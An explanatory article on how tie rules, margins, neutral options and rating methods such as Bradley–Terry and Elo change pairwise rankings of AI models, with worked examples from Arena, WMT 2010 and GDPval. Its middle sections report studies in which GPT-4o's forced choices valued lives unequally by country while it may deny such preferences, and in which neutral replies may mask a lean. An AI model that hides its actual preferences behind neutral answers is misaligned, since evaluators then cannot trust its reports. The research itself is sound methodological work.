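# How ties, margins and normalization choices change the results of pairwise comparisons between AI models

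## From single judgments to a ranking of models

In a pairwise comparison of AI models, a judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or that neither is. The judge can be a person or another language model. Evaluators collect many of these verdicts, calculate how often each model wins, and usually convert the wins into ratings and a ranked table. Psychologists and sports statisticians used paired contests to rank things long before chatbots existed. The method suits language models because many requests, such as for a condolence letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon, have no single correct answer.

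Asking people to compare two answers is also more practical than asking them to grade each one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading scale consistently, so they ask people only which of two answers they prefer.

To turn verdicts into a ranking, an evaluator has to decide, for instance, how to count ties and whether a strong preference should count for more than a narrow one. Each of these decisions is a convention, a scoring choice that a competent evaluator could reasonably have made differently. Some changes of convention only shift the scores slightly. A change is a reversal if it alters which model comes out ahead, or whether a model passes a threshold, on the same data.

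### One comparison, from prompt to win rate

The best-known public example of the method is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described it as the go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems.

A visitor to Arena's site types a prompt, such as a request to explain compound interest to a child, and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor, who is not paid, votes for the better answer, and only then does the site reveal which models wrote them. Votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models until one seems better, or may press one of two other buttons that Chiang and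 colleagues describe, "tie" and "both are bad".

In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Its text leaderboard of November 22, 2026 had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). The site now has separate boards for web development, search, images and video, most of which work the same way. But the board for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, uses scores based on what happened during real working sessions instead of head-to-head votes.

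The steps barely change when the judge is a language model. An evaluator writes a fixed set of prompts, collects answers from two models, and asks a third model which answer is better. Two early benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to approximate human judgment. A later one, Arena-Hard-Auto, has 500 prompts and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as its judges, according to LLM Stats' *Arena Hard*. Evaluators use model judges for their low cost and speed, since a program can judge thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

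A basic ranking uses very little of the original exchange. To fit one with *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind LMArena's leaderboards, a user needs only three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. Suppose models A and B have met 100 times, and A won 59 comparisons, B won 31 and 10 were ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, a rule called half credit, A's win rate is 64 percent.

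In the early Arena data that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 68 percent against an older version of GPT-4 over 2,564 comparisons, and the older version had a win rate of 32 percent. The two figures add up to 100, as they do for every pair in that table, so the researchers must already have dropped or split the ties.

### From win rates to ratings

A win rate is almost all you need to rank two models that have been compared with each other 100 times. Arena, however, has 427 models, which make 90,951 possible pairs. Many of those pairs have presumably never been compared, and the number of comparisons varies widely among the rest. Among the twelve models whose head-to-head results Chiang and colleagues published, one pair had been compared 3,053 times and a few others only 30. A win rate would also overstate the strength of a model that was compared mostly with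 weak ones.

The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each competitor i a single strength score, s_i, and deriving every win probability from the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). If two AI models have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of winning. As the gap between their scores widens, the higher-scored model's probability of winning approaches 1 but never reaches it. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 1,000 to every score changes none of them. A rating is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other ratings from the same table.

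A computer fits the scores by finding the set that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. With two models, the gap can be calculated by hand, and A's win rate of 64 percent gives ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.575. With three or more models, the formula also predicts results for pairs that were never compared. If A beats B and B beats C, each 64 percent of the time, the two gaps add up to 1.15 and A should beat C about 76 percent of the time.

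That last step is an assumption that can fail. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as an example. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of scores can reproduce the results, because scores always rank the competitors in a single order.

Leaderboards generally rescale these scores to resemble Elo chess ratings. On the Elo scale, the win probability is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry curve in different units, with one unit of Bradley–Terry score equal to about 174 Elo points. The gap of 0.575 between A and B becomes 100 Elo points, which means that the stronger model should win 64 percent of the time.

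| Gap in Elo points | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 26 | 53.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Elo's own method of computing ratings is different from fitting a Bradley–Terry model, even though the curve is the same. It changes the two ratings after every comparison:

r′ = r + K(outcome − expected)

The outcome is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and normally 0.5 for a tie. The expected value is the win probability that the current ratings imply. The evaluator chooses K, which sets how far a single result can move a rating. If K is 32 and A is rated 1,100 and B 1,000, A's expected value is 0.64. A gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points, if it wins, and drops about 20.5 points if it loses. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

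An Elo rating therefore depends on the order of the verdicts, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses them all at once and ignores their order. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that scores updated one result at a time never converge, which is useful if the competitors are changing but a drawback if they are not. Chess players improve with practice, but a particular version of a language model mostly stays the same, so it has a true score that the estimate can converge to if the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold.

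Arena published Elo ratings at first. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) puts Arena's switch to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. Chiang and colleagues say Arena switched because Bradley–Terry scores are better for statistical estimation. Journalists still tend to call Arena's numbers Elo scores.

The final step is to sort the models by score, so a model's rank is one plus the number of models with a higher score. Arena now also prints a rank spread, the range of places the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores, beside each rank.

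Two evaluators may rank the same models differently, and Kendall's tau measures how closely their rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. If one ranking is A, B, C and the other is A, C, B, then two pairs agree (A with B, A with C) and one disagrees (B with C), so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

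### Where conventions enter

The first convention is which replies a judge may give, and it is set before any judge has seen an answer. Arena lets judges pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers. A comparison tool from NVIDIA has five grades, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Its annotators can also reject both answers or skip the pair. Changing the options means collecting new verdicts, so for this convention alone, a reversal means a change in the results that appears when the question to the judge stays the same but the data do not.

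The evaluator must decide how to count ties, and giving each model half a win is only one option. If the judge also rated how much better one answer was, the evaluator must decide whether "much better" counts for more than "slightly better". If the judge instead gave each answer a numerical score, the evaluator must choose the smallest difference that counts as a win. The term "margin" refers to both the strength of a preference and this minimum difference.

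The evaluator next decides whether and how to correct for bias in the verdicts. A judge may favour an answer because of where it appears on the screen or in the prompt (position bias), or because it is long. Safety comparisons also involve a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs without the thing being measured. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12 percent of prompts that contain an attack, and to 5 percent of the same prompts without it. The effect of the attack is 7 percentage points if the evaluator subtracts the base rate, and 12 if not.

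The last step is aggregation, which uses a rule to turn many verdicts into one score or ranking. Examples of such rules are Elo, Bradley–Terry and a plain average of win rates. This step also includes the choice of opponents. Models can be compared with one another freely, as on Arena, or each can be compared with the same fixed opponent, called an anchor.

### Chance, and why a few points matter

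A ranking can also change because of chance variation in the votes, which statisticians call sampling noise. Suppose models A and B are equally good and 100 people vote, with no ties. In more than a third of such trials, one model or the other will get at least 55 votes by luck. That lead may well disappear in a second batch of votes.

Sampling noise shrinks as votes accumulate, and an evaluator can estimate its size from the data. More votes don't remove the effect of conventions, such as the rule for counting ties. If model A leads under one rule and model B leads under another, ten million more votes of the same kind won't change which model leads under each rule. The ± figure that leaderboards print beside a score measures only sampling noise, because the evaluator computes it after fixing the conventions.

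Both problems matter most when scores are very close, as they are at the top of Arena. On the text leaderboard of November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Only 26 points separated first place from tenth, and the models from fifth to tenth were within six points of one another. If Arena's points are ordinary Elo points, the leader should beat the tenth-place model less than 54 percent of the time. On the board for software and IT prompts, the same two Gemini models were one point apart (Arena, 2026).

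The printed uncertainty is larger than most of these gaps. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's tables on a Chinese technology site, gave the leader's score as 1,527 ± 10, from 4,255 votes, and the runner-up's as 1,520 ± 5, from 28,856. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty on the seven-point difference is about ± 11. Distinguishing a true seven-point lead from no lead at the usual 95 percent level would take roughly 9,500 head-to-head votes between the two models, and a one-point lead would take around 460,000.

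Differences like these do change models' ranks. In the edition of November 23, IT之家 listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh and Claude Opus 4.6 eighth, both with 1,503 points. A week later, Fable 5.2 had lost one point and the two had swapped places. New votes had come in and the uncertainty on Fable 5.2's score was eight or nine points, so the swap was probably due to noise rather than a change of rules.

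People still act on the rankings. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated based on these scores. A convention that shifts scores by five points could rearrange most of the top ten, but it could not close the 222-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and a small model such as Granite 4.1 8B, which scores 1,305.

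Safety results can be just as close, and they often come with a threshold. A developer might promise to hold back any model with an attack success rate above 5 percent. This rate is the share of adversarial prompts to which a model is judged to have given a harmful answer. On a test of 1,000 prompts, four more answers judged harmful would raise a model's rate from 4.8 to 5.2 percent and block its release.

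## Deciding whether the judge may answer "equal"

In a forced choice, the judge must pick A or B. Other designs add more options, usually "equal", "both bad" or "it depends". A judge who picks "equal" has compared the answers and found no difference worth reporting. "Both bad" means neither answer is good enough, even if one is slightly better. "It depends" means the question leaves out something the judge would need to know.

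The options judges are given can change which model wins. Suppose judges compare models A and B on 100 medical questions and can answer "both bad". They choose "both bad" 60 times, A 25 times and B 15 times. A leads, and the results show that both models answered most of the questions badly. Without that option, the judges have to pick the less bad answer in those 60 cases. If they pick B 36 times and A 24 times, B leads by 51 to 49, and the totals no longer show how often both models failed. Both counts are valid, but only the forced count gives a model credit for the better of two bad answers.

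### How GPT-4o compared lives in different countries

The best-documented dispute over forced choice comes from research on language models' own preferences, where the model is the judge and compares two outcomes instead of two answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order, for 20 answers per pair.

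They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S shape as the Bradley–Terry curve. The variances mean that choices can be less predictable for some outcomes than for others.

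To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes that combined a number N with a country X, and fitted a curve for each country:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves reach the same utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, it was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues described these results as evidence of deeply ingrained biases and said the same model may deny having these preferences when asked directly.

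The logarithm can turn a mild preference into a ten-to-one exchange rate when a model hardly responds to the number of lives. Suppose two countries have the same slope, a = 0.1, and their values of b differ by 0.23. Closing that gap takes ten times as many lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3 and 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23. Yet if the numbers of lives are equal and the two variances add up to 1, the model picks the favoured country only 59 percent of the time. These values are invented, and GPT-4o's real slopes may be steeper.

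Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the hierarchy of countries was related to the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o about every possible pair of the same 11 countries, three times in each direction. They did this once with a four-point scale, which has no midpoint, and once with a five-point scale that had "No preference" in the middle. They then rescaled the ratings to 0–1 and averaged them for each country.

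On the four-point scale, an answer can only score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so every answer puts one country ahead. A country scores 0.5 overall only if its answers happen to balance out. GPT-4o's answers didn't, and they produced a hierarchy of countries much like the one in the original study. The five-point scale adds a midpoint, which GPT-4o chose in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50 and the hierarchy disappeared.

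Khan and colleagues note in a footnote that they averaged ratings, while Mazeika's team derived exchange rates from fitted utility curves. Khan's four-point result therefore reproduces a hierarchy but not the ten-to-one figure. Fitting a curve also requires comparisons between unequal numbers, such as ten lives against a thousand, where midpoint answers may be much less common. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of question.

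A midpoint doesn't always have such a large effect. In another experiment, Khan's team asked five models to compare cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They used scales of four, five and six points. The average ratings differed significantly between scales for five of the six cultural dimensions, but the differences were small. The standard deviation of the averages across the three scales was between 0.03 and 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1. One likely reason for the contrast is that developers train models to treat human lives as equal, whereas the models have no similar default answer for cover letters.

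### The case for forcing a choice

Forced choice, a common technique in behavioural economics, can reveal weak preferences. A judge who slightly favours A may answer "equal" every time, which hides the preference from the evaluator. If the same judge has to choose and picks A 55 percent of the time, about 400 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish that from a coin flip. A preference of this size could matter a lot in a system that makes millions of decisions.

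Forced choices can still reveal indifference if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when it must choose. Averaging over both orders turns those answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities fitted this way predicted new choices better for a wide range of models.

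In the later conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues further supported the method by comparing GPT-4o with a simulated judge that answers at random. Utilities fitted to the random answers predicted 50.3 percent of held-out choices, against 92.0 percent for GPT-4o. They also added an argument that order effects don't contaminate the data as long as the utilities predict well after averaging. In their robustness checks, the utilities stayed much the same when they changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or placed the question in a long software log.

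This is good evidence that GPT-4o's forced answers aren't noise, but it is weaker evidence about countries. The 92 percent comes from the list of 500 varied outcomes, where many pairs are lopsided. For example, almost any judge would rather see poverty fall than receive a kayak. A high score on that list doesn't show that comparisons between a Nigerian and an Italian life are equally consistent. The robustness checks changed the wording around the two options but never included a third, so they can't address Khan's objection.

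The other argument for forced choice is that developers teach models to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects, so "no preference" might be a learned phrase that hides a disposition. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, relies on the reasoning that models trained to seem neutral still reveal biased associations when they have to choose. If that's right, the midpoint in Khan's experiment let GPT-4o repeat what it had learned to say.

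### Telling indifference from evasion

Khan's experiment can't show whether GPT-4o was indifferent or evasive, because GPT-4o answered "no preference" every time, leaving no other answers to examine. When a judge gives the neutral answer only some of the time, an evaluator can check whether its other answers split about evenly between the two options, as they should if the judge is indifferent.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests models for social bias with and without a neutral option. A simplified version of its questions asks whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher, with no further information. The paper measures the gap between the shares of choices for each group, so 0 means parity and 1 means that the model always chose the same group. When ten models had to say whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic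 statement, they mostly chose the man, with gaps from 0.45 to 0.99. A neutral option reduced the number of definite answers, but those that remained were still highly skewed. Models that claimed to be choosing at random didn't choose evenly either.

This is the best support for the view that neutral replies can hide a lean, and a reason not to use a high rate of neutral replies as a measure of fairness. But the definite answers may come from the questions with the strongest stereotypes. If so, their skew overstates the lean on the questions where the model stayed neutral. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found much smaller gaps on most of their benchmarks when they asked about one group at a time, for instance whether the school should hire Mary. They interpret the forced comparison as exposing a latent bias, but the comparison may partly create that bias, since the model has to choose between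 Mary and James based only on their names.

Work on simulated users illustrates that objection. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described to a model an imaginary person with no preference about colour saturation, and asked whether the person would use a bright orange or a muted grey phone case. The researchers then changed only the person's appetite for financial or other risk, which should have made no difference to such choices. Across five models and a large set of test scenarios, choices on unrelated matters shifted noticeably in 38 to 76 percent of cases. Many of the models could still correctly report that the person had no preference.

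Both sides of the dispute can use this result. It shows that a model may report neutrality accurately and still make choices that aren't neutral, as the defenders of forced choice suspect. But it also shows that forced choices can consistently favor one option without reflecting any preference about the subject of the question, since the lean towards orange came from the sentence about risk. Offering an explicit "indifferent" reply didn't reliably fix the problem. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, it either left the shifts large or, in one model, also suppressed most of the response to risk that the prompt was supposed to produce.

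An evaluator can also improve one of the options and check whether the choices shift toward it, as in the example of the money and the car. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) did this with 100 statements from Mazeika's list, writing seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and comparing every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model really prefers what it picks, a statement's win rate should never fall as the statement gets better. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 41.3 percent of the seven-step win-rate curves never fell. The share rose to 58.6 percent when the model could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3 percent with reasoning.

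The test is severe, since one small dip is enough to fail a curve. It's also too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A judge that always answers "A" produces a flat curve, at 50 percent for every step after averaging over both orders. The evaluator should therefore also check that the curve rises. Even so, Ajayi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a good fit to one fixed list of outcomes amounts to a coherent set of values.

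There is little sign that models stop trying on tasks with a correct answer when they are allowed not to choose, though some evaluators worry about this. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models hard selection problems and included "none of the above" among the replies. No model chose it when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61 percent of the time and a Claude 4.5 model only 3 percent, so the models chose it too rarely. But models may be much more willing to avoid questions about values, which have no answer key.

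The evidence on how GPT-4o values lives in different countries doesn't fully support either team's strongest claims. GPT-4o leaned towards some countries when it had to choose, but declined to choose when a neutral answer was allowed. Nobody in this exchange has shown that the lean would persist in a real task, such as dividing up medical aid. It might not, because *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences between countries shift with the context in which they are deployed. Consistently neutral answers also don't prove that the model would treat everyone equally.

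### When most answers are neutral

Adding neutral replies creates another problem if judges choose them most of the time. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how large this problem can be by varying only the replies that 24 language models could give. The study examined whether the models act on the values they endorse.

They first asked each model about its stated preferences, meaning which of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, should take priority in general. Pairing 16 values in both orders and with five wordings gave 1,200 questions per model. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions, each of which supports certain values. In a typical scenario, the model is an AI system that monitors a clinical trial. Each action the model chooses counts as a win for the values behind it, and they ranked the values by Elo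 ratings computed from these wins.

The researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. It has the same range as Kendall's tau but uses the distances between ranks instead of counting pairs. They first ran the comparison with forced choices throughout, then allowed "equal" and "depends" as extra replies for the stated preferences, and finally allowed them for both.

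When the models could answer neutrally about their stated preferences, they did so 48.2 to 100 percent of the time. In the dilemmas, the rates varied even more by model family. Llama models mostly kept choosing an action, while some small Mistral models gave neutral replies to nearly every dilemma. Mahajan and colleagues left all neutral answers out of the rankings because widespread ties would have made a strict order from 1 to 16 impossible. They also excluded models with neutrality rates above 99 percent from the comparison of correlations.

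| Where the model could answer "equal" or "depends" | Agreement between stated and revealed rankings | Correlation between that agreement and general capability, 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Stated preferences only | Much higher; Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Stated and revealed preferences | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

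Depending on the row, a reader could conclude that Llama 3.1 405B hardly acts on its stated values or that it mostly does. The last column is just as unstable. More capable models appear more consistent in the middle row, but the other two rows show no clear relationship between capability and consistency.

Mahajan's team explains the rise in the middle row by arguing that a model allowed to answer "depends" gives definite answers only where it has a firm priority, and that firm priorities are more likely to show up in its actions. This is plausible, and it would mean that the forced-choice answers mixed firm priorities with arbitrary picks.

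The collapse in the bottom row probably has more to do with missing data than with a mismatch between the model's stated values and its choices. If 95 percent of a model's 1,200 stated answers are neutral, 60 definite ones remain, and each of the 16 values appears in only seven or eight of them. A value with two wins, no losses and dozens of neutral answers has a perfect win rate and goes to the top of the ranking. The dilemmas lose data in the same way, so the correlation compares two rankings that are both based on very few answers. Mahajan's team recommends that future studies include neutral answers in the measurement instead of discarding them, which requires a rule for scoring ties.

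### Choosing the replies to fit the question

An evaluator can decide whether to allow "equal" by considering what decision the results will inform. Forced choice suits a decision with only two options, such as which of two answers a product should display. If the goal is to learn whether people notice any difference between two models, the judges need an "equal" option, because the share of "equal" votes is the main result.

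| What the evaluator wants to know | Replies to offer | What to publish with the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer to use when someone must use one | A, B | Number of comparisons |
| Whether there is a noticeable difference | A, B, "equal" | Share of "equal" |
| Whether the better answer is good or safe enough | A, B, "equal", "both bad" | Share of "both bad" |
| Which of two values or principles has priority | A, B, "equal", "it depends" | Shares of "equal" and "it depends", separately |
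| Whether a neutral judge has a hidden lean | A, B in one run; A, B, "equal" in another | Both results, and the split among definite answers in the second run |

The last row takes twice as many runs as the others, but a claim about hidden bias needs both runs. If a lean appears only under forced choice, the evaluator can say "the model favours X when it has to choose", but not "the model values X more". The evaluator should also choose the allowed replies before seeing any results. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design of such studies in advance, since anyone who tries several answer formats can publish the one that produces the most striking hierarchy.

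For the 11 countries, a better experiment would keep the "no preference" option and vary the number of lives. An evaluator could ask GPT-4o to compare 100 lives in Nigeria with 100, 110, 150 and 1,000 in Italy, and then swap the countries. At some point the model should switch from "no preference" to the larger number. If it switches at the same point in both directions, it is treating the two countries alike. If it switches at 110 lives in one direction and 1,000 in the other, it favors one country, which its "no preference" answers had concealed, and the evaluator has measured the size of that preference without forcing a choice.

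## Counting ties

If judges may answer "equal", the evaluator has to decide how to score a tie. Let w, t and l be the shares of comparisons that a model wins, ties and loses, so that w + t + l = 1. Evaluators turn these shares into a single score in four ways. The table applies each to the earlier example, in which model A won 59 comparisons, model B won 31 and 10 were ties.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
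|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | w + t | 69% | 41% |
| Wins only | w | 59% | 31% |
| Half credit | w + t/2 | 64% | 36% |
| Ties dropped | w/(w + l) | 65.6% | 34.4% |

A "win rate" may count a tie as a win, as no win or as half a win. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, credits a system with a task's full dollar value if it beats or ties a human expert. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares AI agents on research tasks and counts a tie as a win for neither. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses Arena votes and counts a tie as half a win for each model.

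All four rules have the form w + c × t, where c is the fraction of its ties that a model gets credit for. It is 1 for wins or ties, 0 for wins only and 1/2 for half credit. Dropping the ties looks different, but a little algebra gives

w/(w + l) = w + t × w/(w + l)

so it shares out the ties in the same proportion as the comparisons that had a winner. Each rule is therefore a guess about how the judges would have voted if they had been forced to choose. Of the ten ties in the example, A gets all ten under wins or ties, none under wins only, five under half credit and about 6.6 if the evaluator drops them.

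### A translation contest with two winners

The clearest documented case of tie counting reversing the order of systems comes from the 2010 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, which runs a yearly contest in which people judge the output of translation systems. That year, judges saw a sentence, a human reference translation and five systems' attempts, and ranked the attempts from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking yielded ten pairwise verdicts. The official score counted both wins and ties. The organizers also published a score that counted only wins, but did not mention that it put the systems in a different order.

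*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) examines the English-to-Czech results, where each system had about 1,500 comparisons. The first two columns below are from the paper, and the others are calculated from them.

| System | Wins or ties | Wins only | Ties | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINEB | 70.4 | 49.1 | 21.3 | 59.75 | 62.4 |
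| CU-BOJAR | 65.6 | 45.0 | 20.6 | 55.30 | 56.7 |
| UEDIN | 62.2 | 39.6 | 22.6 | 50.90 | 51.2 |
| PC-TRANS | 62.1 | 49.4 | 12.7 | 55.75 | 56.6 |
| CU-TECTO | 60.1 | 44.1 | 16.0 | 52.10 | 52.5 |
| EUROTRANS | 54.0 | 39.3 | 14.7 | 46.65 | 46.1 |

PC-TRANS ranks fourth when ties count as wins and first when only wins count. Four of the 15 pairs of systems change order between the two rules, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.47. CU-BOJAR leads PC-TRANS by 3.5 points when ties count as wins and trails it by 4.4 when they don't. Counting each tie as half a win puts PC-TRANS ahead by 0.45 points. Dropping ties altogether puts CU-BOJAR ahead by less than 0.1 points.

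Bojar and colleagues thought that 1,500 comparisons per system should be enough to rule out luck. That is enough for the 7.9-point swing between the rules, which equals the difference between the two systems' tie rates, but less clearly enough for either lead. If the comparisons were independent, the swing would be nearly six standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error), while the leads of 3.5 and 4.4 points would be only two to two and a half. The true uncertainty is larger because ten verdicts come from each ranking. So CU-BOJAR clearly tied more often than PC-TRANS, but it isn't clear that either one translated better.

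The difference in ties probably arose because PC-TRANS was unlike its competitors. It was a commercial system that its makers had tuned by hand over a long period, using very different resources from the other entrants. Judges could usually tell its output from the rest, whether it was better or worse. Bojar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the preliminary results of the next contest. Four systems resembling Moses, an open-source translation toolkit, beat CU-TECTO when ties were counted along with wins, but lost to it when only wins were counted.

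This could matter on AI leaderboards too, since developers release families of similar models. Suppose a model wins 70 percent of its comparisons with unrelated models, with no ties, and a fifth of all its comparisons are against a near-twin that it always ties. Its score is 76 percent if wins and ties both count, 56 percent if only wins count, and 66 percent if ties get half credit. It stays at 70 percent only if ties are dropped.

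Bojar and colleagues recommended dropping ties. They argued that counting ties as wins favours systems that tie often, while counting them as losses favours systems that rarely tie. But dropping ties hides how often the judges saw no difference. A model with 2 wins, 1 loss and 97 ties scores 67 percent, the same as one with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives them 50.5 and 65 percent, which better describes how much a user would gain by switching.

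### When the rules can disagree

A few lines of algebra show which rankings a tie rule can reverse. Write h for a model's half-credit score, w + t/2. Then wins or ties is h + t/2, and wins only is h − t/2. For two models, let Δh be the difference between their half-credit scores and Δt the difference between their tie rates. The first model's lead is

- Δh + Δt/2 under wins or ties
- Δh − Δt/2 under wins only

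Changing the credit for a tie from 0 to 1 reverses the order of two systems exactly when their half-credit gap is smaller than half the difference in their tie rates, or |Δh| < |Δt|/2. CU-BOJAR and PC-TRANS easily meet this condition, with a half-credit gap of 0.45 and half the difference in tie rates equal to 3.95. ONLINEB and PC-TRANS barely meet it, with corresponding values of 4.0 and 4.3. ONLINEB and CU-BOJAR have almost the same tie rate and a half-credit gap of 4.45, so no fixed credit between 0 and 1 can reverse their order.

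Two models with scores w + c × t are level when c, the credit for a tie, equals −Δw/Δt, where Δw and Δt are the differences in their wins and ties. For CU-BOJAR and PC-TRANS, this break-even credit is 4.4/7.9, or about 0.56. PC-TRANS leads if a tie counts as half a win, but CU-BOJAR leads if it counts as 0.6. For ONLINEB and PC-TRANS, the break-even credit is about 0.03, so PC-TRANS leads only if a tie is worth almost nothing, and most evaluators can treat ONLINEB's lead as safe.

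Giving ties half credit and dropping them always put a model on the same side of 50 percent, but they can rank two models differently. Dropping ties multiplies a model's distance from 50 percent by 1/(1 − t), where t is the share of its comparisons that are ties. With half credit, CU-BOJAR is 5.30 points above 50 percent and PC-TRANS is 5.75 points above. CU-BOJAR has more ties, so dropping them moves it ahead, at 6.67 points above 50 percent against 6.59. Below 50 percent, dropping ties lowers scores, which puts the model with more ties at a disadvantage. The ranking can reverse only if the two models' scores are already close or one model ties far more often than the other.

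A tie rule has little effect when ties are rare. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, only 4 of 168 pairs of agents are tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other. These ties arise because the researchers round scores to three decimals. The second count leaves out one task on which five entries all scored 1.000. Including it would have added ten ties, one for each pair of those entries, and under a wins-only rule none of the five would have earned a win against another.

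Changing the tie rule can't swap the ranks of two models that meet only each other. Every tie for one is also a tie for the other, so their tie rates are equal, Δt is zero, and the model with more wins leads under all four rules. A swap requires at least one other opponent, and a single shared anchor is enough. Suppose A has 50 wins, 10 ties and 40 losses against the anchor, and B has 45 wins, 25 ties and 30 losses. A leads 50 to 45 under wins only, but B leads 70 to 60 under wins or ties.

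### GDPval and the 50 percent line

Even with only one opponent, the tie rule can matter if results are judged against a threshold. If two models each win 35 percent of their comparisons with each other and tie the remaining 30 percent, both developers can truthfully report that their model matched or beat its rival 65 percent of the time.

The best-known case is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark made from real work, such as spreadsheets and sales presentations, in 44 occupations. An expert in the relevant occupation sees a request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional, and ranks the pieces (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each comparison took over an hour to grade on average.

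In its announcement of GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave three versions of the result. The table adds the figures that follow from them.

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties (reported) | 70.9% | 74.1% | 38.8% |
| Clear wins (reported) | 49.8% | 60.0% | 35.5% |
| "No ties" (reported) | 61.0% | 67.6% | 37.1% |
| Ties | 21.1% | 14.1% | 3.3% |
| Losses | 29.1% | 25.9% | 61.2% |
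| Half credit | 60.35% | 67.05% | 37.15% |
| Ties dropped | 63.1% | 69.8% | 36.7% |

OpenAI led with the 70.9 percent figure and called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform at or above a human expert level. If only wins count, the model scores 49.8 percent, so experts did not prefer its work in most comparisons. They still preferred it far more often than the human's work, which won 29.1 percent. The choice of rule doesn't change whether GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5 passes 50 percent, since Pro is above that mark in every row that gives a score and GPT-5 is below it.

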